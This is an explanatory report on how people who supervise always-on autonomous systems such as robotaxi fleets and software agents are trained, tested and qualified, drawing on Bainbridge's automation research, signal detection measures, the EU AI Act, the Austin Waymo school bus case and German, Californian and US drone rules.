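# Competence, Training and Shift Handoff for People Who Supervise Always-On Autonomous Systems

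## The job of supervising a system that runs around the clock

An always-on autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without step-by-step human direction and keeps running across shifts, nights and weekends. The people who supervise it work for the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. They watch the system, answer its requests and can stop it. A full-time supervisor works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so colleagues cover roughly three quarters of the time the system is running. Much of what a supervisor deals with therefore began, or will end, on someone else's shift.

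*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Being present is therefore not enough. In this account, oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This requires a supervisor with enough understanding to see when something must be done and enough control to do it. A supervisor who has the responsibility without that control gives others the false impression that a human is in charge.

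### Robotaxis and software agents

The two clearest examples today are fleets of robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and groups of software agents. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its driverless service was open in 14 American cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

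Chinese fleets are roughly similar in size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*.

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and other software. A language model by itself only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that it becomes an agent when engineers place it inside software that supplies tools, memory and permissions. They compare agents along several dimensions, two of which matter a great deal for a supervisor. Delegated authority ranges from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that a person approves,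 to changing things directly. Temporal persistence ranges from giving a single answer to performing duties that recur for as long as the system exists.

An always-on agent is by definition highly persistent, but it can have any amount of authority. Zhu and Cai also separate the things that may persist: conversation context, memory of past events, learned skills, and the authority to act. An agent can keep one without keeping the others, so it could still hold a permission after losing all record of why somebody granted it.

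Agents are harder to count than cars. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. In a sponsored article, 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), Baidu reports that the number of agents active in its own offices on an average day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and that the tasks they completed each week rose from about 84,000 to more than a million. None of these figures separates agents that work through the night from agents that stop when their user goes home, so the number of always-on agents is unknown.

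How much these agents may do unsupervised is also changing. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent either let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks, without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Part of this one-month drop may be due to who answered the survey, and the figures combine current practice with plans.

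### Approving, watching and answering

Supervisors do their work in three quite different ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one job.

One way to supervise a system is to approve single actions. The system prepares an action, then waits for a person to approve or reject it. A rule fixed in advance determines which actions need permission, so the system does not have to recognise that it is in difficulty. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works like this unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is above 40 percent. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, people were involved in 87 percent of the actions that agents took on the simplest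 tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex. One likely reason is that tasks with more steps take more work to approve. A user who switches approval off has in effect granted standing approval for a whole class of future actions.

Watching and intervening is a different task because the system keeps running while the supervisor follows its work, and the supervisor has to notice when something looks wrong and step in. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of its turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops) and experienced users in around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people who no longer approve each step watch the work and interrupt when they need to. That is plausible, though someone who used to refuse bad steps at the approval prompt would have to interrupt more often after switching the prompt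 off, even without watching more closely. The data also describe people, mostly programmers, working at their own keyboards in sessions they started. A supervisor who takes over a running agent at midnight is in a worse position because they did not set the task.

The third way is to respond to the system's requests for help. In what Waymo calls remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. A remote assistant looks at live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected, rewinds the recording if necessary, and answers. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path. The car keeps evaluating its surroundings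 while it waits, and its software may reject the advice.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that these assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and it rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. This is how about 70 people on duty worldwide could serve 3,000 cars in February 2026. They still get many questions. Hubbard's figures for California show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides. Spread evenly over the quarter, that is about 73 an hour, day and night.

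Answering saves labor because people attend only to the cases that the system passes to them. But if the system does not detect that it needs help, nobody is looking. After a shooting put Waymo's remote staff in the news in March 2026, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to this limit. A bystander or an emergency crew may need someone to intervene at once, and a service built around the car's requests is poorly placed to respond. Until then, the public was largely unaware that such staff existed, according to a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who had written to seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote workers.

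Real jobs mix these ways of supervising. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of those stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time and sought approval or confirmation 11 percent of the time, so the same supervisor may have to both answer questions and give approval. Anthropic does not claim that the agent stops at the right moments.

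### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of what automation does to the person left in charge, and most discussions of the subject still begin with it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts from the designer, who regards human operators as unreliable and inefficient and would like to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to suit human strengths, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

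The supervisor's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails. A takeover happens when something has gone wrong, so it calls for unusual actions, often in a hurry. The person taking over should therefore be more skilled and less busy than the average operator.

But automation has removed the practice that builds the skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also suffers, because people retrieve quickly what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom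 teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Someone who controls a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state, what it will probably do next, and what they have already decided to do about it. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Apart from any loss of long-term skill, a person who has only been monitoring lacks this picture and must act on very little information if an alarm demands quick action.

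Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways the more hopeless of the two duties, although it looks easier. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms can replace the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. But the deployer installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person does, so it is not clear why the operator's judgment should settle the matter.

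She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. This reverses the usual expectation that better automation allows cheaper staff.

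Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's studies and on plants she knew, not on an experiment of her own, and some steps are better supported than others. She also made an exception for plants where alarms come frequently throughout the day, because operators there get plenty of experience in thinking about the process as part of their normal work. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how rare the hard cases are and how much they resemble the ordinary ones.

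Her argument applies in part to a robotaxi fleet. Remote assistants do not steer, so losing manual skill matters less for them than for pilots. But the questions they receive are leftovers in her sense, the cases the car could not resolve alone. Waymo expects its cars to need less help as they improve, and the remaining cases should then be rarer and stranger. In California, however, the rate of remote-assistance stops did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, staying at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. For software agents, Gaube and colleagues regard the older research on automation as a foundation but doubt that it is enough, because the scale and opacity of current AI systems raise problems that chemical plants did not.

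### Sixty agents, six supervisors

A hypothetical firm runs 60 software agents day and night. Six supervisors work each of three eight-hour shifts. Each agent makes one request an hour, such as asking for permission to change a live database, and a supervisor needs four minutes to judge each one properly.

The agents together raise 60 requests an hour, or ten for each supervisor. At four minutes each, ten requests take 40 minutes. If the requests arrive evenly, each supervisor has 20 minutes of every hour left for watching the agents, writing notes, resting and everything else. Each supervisor judges 80 requests over a shift, and the firm's supervisors judge 1,440 over a day. The firm has 18 shifts to fill every day of the week, so if each person works five shifts a week, it needs at least 26 supervisors, some of whom will rarely meet.

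Bainbridge's exception seems to apply here, because supervisors who judge 80 requests a shift get constant practice at it. But they mostly practise approving ordinary requests, and get very little practice at recognising the ones they should reject. If one request in 5,000 conceals a serious fault, the firm will receive one about every three and a half days, but any one supervisor will see one only about every 62 shifts, or once in three months. Supervisors also get no practice in doing the agents' work by hand, which they would need to do if the agents had to stop.

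The firm's managers need to know who is fit to supervise these agents, and whether those people stay fit after a year of mostly routine approvals. They also need to know how many supervisors the work requires, since the current six per shift is an arbitrary number. Finally, they need to know what the outgoing supervisors pass on to the incoming ones at each of the three daily shift changes, including any approval that is still in force although the reason for it has gone.

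## What it means for a supervisor to be competent

A supervisor is competent if they can supervise to a stated standard under real working conditions. In the hypothetical firm with 60 software agents, this means judging ten requests an hour well enough, with the screens and permissions the firm provides, at five in the morning as well as at two in the afternoon. Somebody has to define "well enough", and they may be tempted to settle for something easier to check.

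Knowledge is what people most often accept in place of competence. A supervisor may know that an agent should never delete a live database without a backup, and still approve the deletion because it was labeled routine cleanup in the request. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count someone as competent at a task if they know what to do and are able to do it, and a written exam tests only whether they know what to do.

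A credential is evidence that someone once met a standard, usually for a different task. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter gave the example of judges, who are well trained in judging cases. There was little research, however, on how to improve their judgment of AI advice. A senior database engineer who starts supervising agents is in much the same position. General AI literacy, a broad understanding of what AI systems do and where they fail, is useful to everyone in a company but is an even weaker sign that a person can spot one bad request among hundreds.

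Authority comes from the deployer, which can grant or withdraw it overnight without changing what the supervisor is able to do. Good intentions are separate from both authority and competence, as the Australian debt-recovery scheme Robodebt showed between 2016 and 2019. Robodebt compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where they differed. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator, reports that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

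### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor needs only four things to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose decisions the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The supervisor can be unsure about some of this, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

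Self-control means the supervisor can choose an action and carry it through, which requires keeping their attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep also takes self-control away. Finally, a supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

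On this account, a supervisor who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. A deployer who withholds the stop button, the necessary information or adequate rest therefore weakens its own grounds for blaming the supervisor.

Competence affects oversight through the four conditions, which is why it is not listed as one of them. A competent supervisor is more likely to get the right information, stay attentive and use their powers well, but cannot make up for a stop button that does nothing. Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from the options for intervening to time pressure, and training is the only one they link to all four conditions. They reached these conclusions by conceptual argument and did not test them experimentally.

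Some experimental evidence suggests that the conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether taking away a supervisor's options also makes them worse at noticing faults.

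The EDPS takes the four conditions and the aim of reducing risk from Sterz and colleagues, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. It requires only two things of the supervisor, fitting intentions and the expertise to challenge the system's decisions, such as radiology for a system that reads scans. It leaves the rest mainly to the organisation and the system's designers. Both papers treat expertise as a way to understand the system's decisions, and both recognise that an employer can undermine a supervisor's intentions. The EDPS supports the point about employers with a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

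The two papers differ on self-control. In its summary of the four conditions, the EDPS reduces self-control to being able to override the system when appropriate, and omits attention and sleep, which matter most to someone on a night shift. It also defines an "operator" as a person who is properly trained and has enough authority to override the system. Calling someone an operator in this sense assumes they have the training and authority that a deployer ought to check.

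The EDPS wants training to teach supervisors how the system works, what they are expected to do, which tools let them regain control, and the purpose of their review. Where no objectively right answer exists, they also need criteria for a good decision. They should see real examples of the system failing, since research has found that direct exposure to failures in training can reduce over-reliance on automation.

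### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most prominent attempt to write such requirements into law. Its main rules on oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. Under Article 14(4), which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended to July 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to:

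- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

A well-designed system makes these five things possible, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider could make all five possible and still sell the system to a firm whose supervisors can do none of them. Article 26(2) is meant to close this gap by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act therefore treats competence, training and authority as separate, but it does not define competence, set a required level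 or prescribe a test.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles, though fitting intentions have little direct equivalent. They also find the list in Article 14(4) uneven. It is very concrete about a stop button but vague about understanding, and it singles out automation bias but omits exhaustion and motivation. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although a supervisor may need to understand what information an agent acted on to judge its request.

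Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader because it is not limited to high-risk systems. It has applied since February 2025. Its original text, which the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) preserves, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both this wording and the timetable when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU lawmakers said they relaxed the duty because a strict one did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

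Articles 14 and 26 kept their wording but will apply later, because the technical standards and national authorities needed to implement them were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In December 2026, Article 4 is therefore the only one of the three that applies, and it requires the least of an individual supervisor.

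Even after 2028, many supervisors of always-on systems will fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Motor vehicles and civil aviation belong to Section B of Annex I, and the Omnibus confirms that hardly any of the Act applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of such a product. When the European Commission writes more specific rules for aviation, including drones, it must take into account the Act's design requirements, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. A company running robotaxis in Europe would therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) to show that the remote assistants who advise its cars are competent, though vehicle law may impose other duties.

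Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to a software agent depends on what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category of "agent", so the same technology can be high-risk in one job and not in another. The paper classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that writes and deploys code. The 60 agents in the hypothetical firm, which ask permission to change live databases, would probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26 unless the databases serve a high-risk purpose. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

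### A draft standard with little on competence

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements a company can check. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the Act, although a court may still decide otherwise. The standard for human oversight was to be prEN 18229-1 (the prefix marks a European draft). *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE expected it to include guidance on stating, in a system's instructions, how competent the deployer's supervisors must be.

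The plan then changed, and human oversight now has its own document, prEN 18229-3. The draft that the European standards body CEN sent to its members in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The German standards institute DIN published the human oversight document in August, also as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took public comments until 7 October. It is still a draft, so companies have no finished European standard on human oversight to follow.

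The contents list of this draft includes clauses on overload, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, testing for automation bias, and training material. The only heading that mentions competency requirements concerns people who manually check biometric identifications, such as face matches. The scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British version of the project, partly explains why. The standard is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, whereas the duty to choose competent supervisors falls on deployers. CEN's draft standard on competence in AI, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), covers a different profession.

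Some parts of a supervisor's competence are hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no equally direct way to check whether a supervisor properly understands a system or remains aware of their own tendency to trust it.

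### Measuring competence

Performance is easier to test than awareness, at least when the task is to approve or reject requests. But the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of competence. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a supervisor who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time and catches none of the harmful ones. The measure gets worse as harmful requests become rarer.

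Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering in the 1950s, avoids this problem by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the supervisor stops. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that they stop by mistake. In a simple model, each request falls on a scale of how suspicious it looks to the supervisor. Harmless requests form a bell curve around a low value and harmful ones form another around a higher value, with some overlap. The supervisor stops every request above some threshold.

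The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A supervisor with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, this supervisor catches 9 of them and wrongly stops about 50 of the 990 harmless ones.

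| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught (of 10) | Harmless requests stopped (of 990) | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99% | cannot be calculated |
| Stops 1 in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | about 50 | 94% | 0 |
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 73% | 1% | 7.3 | about 10 | 99% | 2.9 |
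| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 98% | 20% | 9.8 | about 198 | 80% | 2.9 |

The supervisor who stops requests at random makes nearly as many correct decisions as the skilled one, but has a d′ of zero because they are equally likely to stop harmful and harmless requests. A supervisor who approves everything also fails to tell the requests apart, although the formula gives no value for them because both rates are zero and z(0) is minus infinity.

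The last three supervisors in the table are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and differ only in how suspicious a request must look before they stop it. Training can improve the ability to tell them apart (d′), but the threshold is largely a matter of policy, because it depends on how many interruptions the deployer will accept to catch one more harmful request. A manager who orders retraining after a supervisor misses a harmful request may be trying to improve the supervisor's skill when the threshold is too high.

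An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The officers may have accepted recommendations without checking them, or they may have correctly rejected the 5 percent that were wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor needs to know how often officers disagreed with the system when it was right and how often they disagreed when it was wrong.

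In the firm with 60 agents, only one request in 5,000 conceals a serious fault. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a hit rate of 90 percent, the firm's supervisors would wrongly stop about 72 of its 1,440 daily requests and catch a real fault about every four days. That is roughly 280 wrong stops for each fault caught, which would tempt a manager to tell the supervisors to be less strict. To catch 90 percent of the faults with only one or two wrong stops a day, they would need a d′ of about 4.4.

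Rare faults also make the hit rate hard to measure. A supervisor who catches 9 out of 10 harmful requests might have a true hit rate between about 56 percent and almost 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval). In this firm, a supervisor would take more than two years to see ten real faults. The deployer therefore has to create test cases, for instance by hiding cases with known answers among real work, which are called seeded tests. It also has to run some of them at night, because a good score on a quiet morning does not show that a supervisor is competent under real working conditions.

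A d′ score describes a person's performance with a particular interface and a particular mix of requests. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the supervisor's ability to identify them. They treat taking over from a failing system as a separate way for oversight to be effective, and d′ does not measure it. The method also works less well for supervisors who watch a running system than for those who approve requests. Someone watching makes no separate decision each time they rightly leave the system alone, so there is no natural total from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. And d′ counts all harmful requests equally, although deleting a customer database is worse than deleting a test file.

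### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and nobody crashed.

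The car behaved correctly until a human assistant answered it. In signal detection terms, the assistant's answer was a miss, and a single miss is very little evidence of the assistant's hit rate. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet titled its 2026 article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*, but the safety board's findings are preliminary and it has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

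The assistant may not have known what active signals on a school bus look like. If so, Waymo could fix the problem by teaching assistants with pictures and video and testing them before they start. Requiring a driving licence might help with this kind of ignorance, but with little else. The details of Texas law matter less, because the car's prompt was about what the assistant could see, not whether the car was allowed to pass.

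Inattention needs a different remedy from ignorance. An assistant who knows what stop arms look like may glance at the screen, see other cars driving past the bus and conclude that it is not loading. More lessons about school buses would not help this person much. Practice in checking the lights and arms before the traffic might help, but the deployer should also look at assistants' workload, their hours and how quickly it expects an answer. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such inattention would be a failure of self-control, while ignorance is a lack of epistemic access.

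A poor view would also be a lack of epistemic access, but lessons about buses could not fix it. Three of the cars passed in the lane between the Waymo car and the bus and might have blocked the camera for a moment. Flashing lights can also look dark in a single frame. Waymo says its assistants have live video and can rewind it, so training could teach them to rewind it and to refuse to answer when they cannot see enough. Refusing only works if the interface lets them answer "I can't tell" and the car then stays where it is.

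The wording of the question may have caused the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. It also omits that the car will drive on if the answer is "No". Waymo could train its assistants on what the car does after each answer, but it would do better to split the question and require a second look before any answer that lets a stopped car proceed.

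Waymo could find out which explanation is right by showing the same recording to a few dozen assistants who have not heard about the case. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the original assistant probably had a lapse of attention or a gap in their own knowledge, and a short interview might show which. If many answer incorrectly, Waymo could show other groups a clearer video, or ask them two separate questions, and see which change helps. If neither change helps, the assistants probably share a gap in knowledge, and the training course needs to change.

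Under the definition of competence used here, the assistant was not necessarily incompetent. If most trained people would have given the same answer with the same view and the same question, then nobody can do this task to an acceptable standard under its real working conditions, and replacing the assistant would change nothing. Better assistants would not fix every case in Austin either. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo said in December 2025 that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, a month before the assistant in Novi answered "No".

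## Entry qualifications and who must hold them

A qualification is the formal evidence of competence that someone needs before starting a job. Lawmakers have to choose evidence that an official can check, and their choices for autonomous systems vary widely. Germany requires the person who supervises a driverless car to have an engineering background. California makes the company certify each remote assistant for each type of request they answer. A nearly final US federal drone rule would drop the individual licence and hold the company responsible for its staff.

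Much of this variety comes from differences between the jobs. Working out why a car has stopped requires different knowledge from telling whether a school bus is loading children.

### Germany's technical supervisor

A driverless car in Germany may use public roads only inside an area that the authorities have approved, and a suitable person must act as its *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. Section 14 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the federal regulation on approving and operating such cars, defines who is suitable. In the version amended in May 2026, the supervisor needs:

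- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- the manufacturer's training on the vehicle, successfully completed;
- a valid driving licence of the class that the vehicle requires;
- a clean enough record, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and two registers of drivers.

A person with more than three penalty points may not supervise an autonomous car. Germany withdraws a driving licence at eight points, so someone with five may still drive.

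The engineering requirement makes sense for one of the supervisor's duties, which is investigating why a car has stopped. When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it puts itself into what German law calls a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping. Before letting the car continue, the supervisor must find out what triggered this and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. If the stopped car endangers traffic, it must leave the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data. An engineer is a reasonable choice for this diagnostic work, but a degree is much weaker evidence that someone can understand a confusing street scene in a few seconds.

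Section 14 does not require the technical supervisor to have work experience, so a graduate could go straight from university to the manufacturer's course and then to the job. The regulation is stricter about the people responsible for maintaining the cars, who need either a master craftsman's certificate or an engineering qualification with at least three years' work in the motor trade.

The technical supervisor may delegate work to assistants. The regulation requires assistants to have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but not a degree. At least once a year, the manufacturer must train them in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. The course ends with a practical test in which the assistant deals with simulated malfunctions. Assistants need a driving licence only if they will drive the vehicle manually or clear it to carry out a manoeuvre.

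By contrast, Section 14 states no renewal requirement for the supervisor. Someone who completed the manufacturer's course in 2026 could still be in charge in 2031 and signing off assistants who have trained five times on software that the supervisor has never studied. The wording permits this, although a sensible company would not let it happen. The practical test is the only part of Section 14 that directly measures performance, and it applies to the assistants rather than the supervisor.

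Under the regulation, a company applying for an operating area must declare that its staff meet these conditions. It must also report every added or replaced person without delay and submit the same paperwork for them. If the conditions no longer hold, the authority must revoke the area's approval, and the cars may not run there. A German deployer that loses its only qualified supervisor could therefore have to stop its whole service.

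### California's certificate for each type of request

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, adopted in April 2026, allows a company to assign a car's request only to a remote assistant whom it has trained and certified for that type of request (§ 227.40). Every assistant first takes foundational training, with assessments, on the driving system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else, and then trains for the specific type of request. The company must keep a record that shows at any moment which requests each assistant may answer.

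This is closer to competence as defined earlier, because the assessment has to show whether a person is ready for the actual task. But the section does not define "type", so both broad and narrow schemes seem to comply. A company could put every question about what the cameras show into one type, so that a single certificate covers traffic cones, police officers' gestures and school buses. Or it could make school buses a separate type and include pictures of active and inactive signals in the test. The assistant in Novi who gave the wrong answer about the Austin bus might have held a valid certificate under the broad scheme and failed the test under the narrow one.

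The company also writes the course, sets the pass mark, marks the test and issues the certificate. The state receives a course outline and a description, and an updated version within ten business days of any material change. Section 227.40 sets no expiry date for the certificate, but it requires the company to remove at once any assistant who no longer meets the requirements. That works well for an expired driving licence, which has a date on it, but without a retest the company may not find out that an assistant's knowledge has faded.

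The California DMV is much stricter about remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time, than about remote assistants. Remote drivers must have a state permit, three years of continuous licensing, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Companies must also explain how they will limit remote drivers' fatigue. The section on assistants does not require this, although assistants also work nights.

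The boundary matters because job titles do not follow it. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. In California, they would be remote drivers while doing so, regardless of their job titles.

Sections 227.38 and 227.40 are part of the state's testing rules. For commercial services, the same order requires the company to describe in its safety case (its structured argument that the cars are safe enough) how it trains remote staff.

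### Drones without licensed pilots

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a rule designed for a certified remote pilot who keeps the drone in sight, alone or with the help of observers. The proposed Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Part 108 would move the burden of compliance from individual pilots to the organisation and make the organisation responsible for training.

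The rule is not yet law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from that date to finish, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December. The staff requirements are known only from the proposal, and the final text may differ.

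The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two posts. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, and for ensuring that everyone else is properly trained. Flight coordinators oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary, so they are supervisors in the sense used here. Neither post requires an FAA pilot's certificate. Companies with larger, faster or heavier drones, or bigger fleets, would need a full operating certificate and a training programme. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this a "corporate responsibility model" and notes that the FAA would have to accept the training programme. The FAA would then leave the company to check individual staff.

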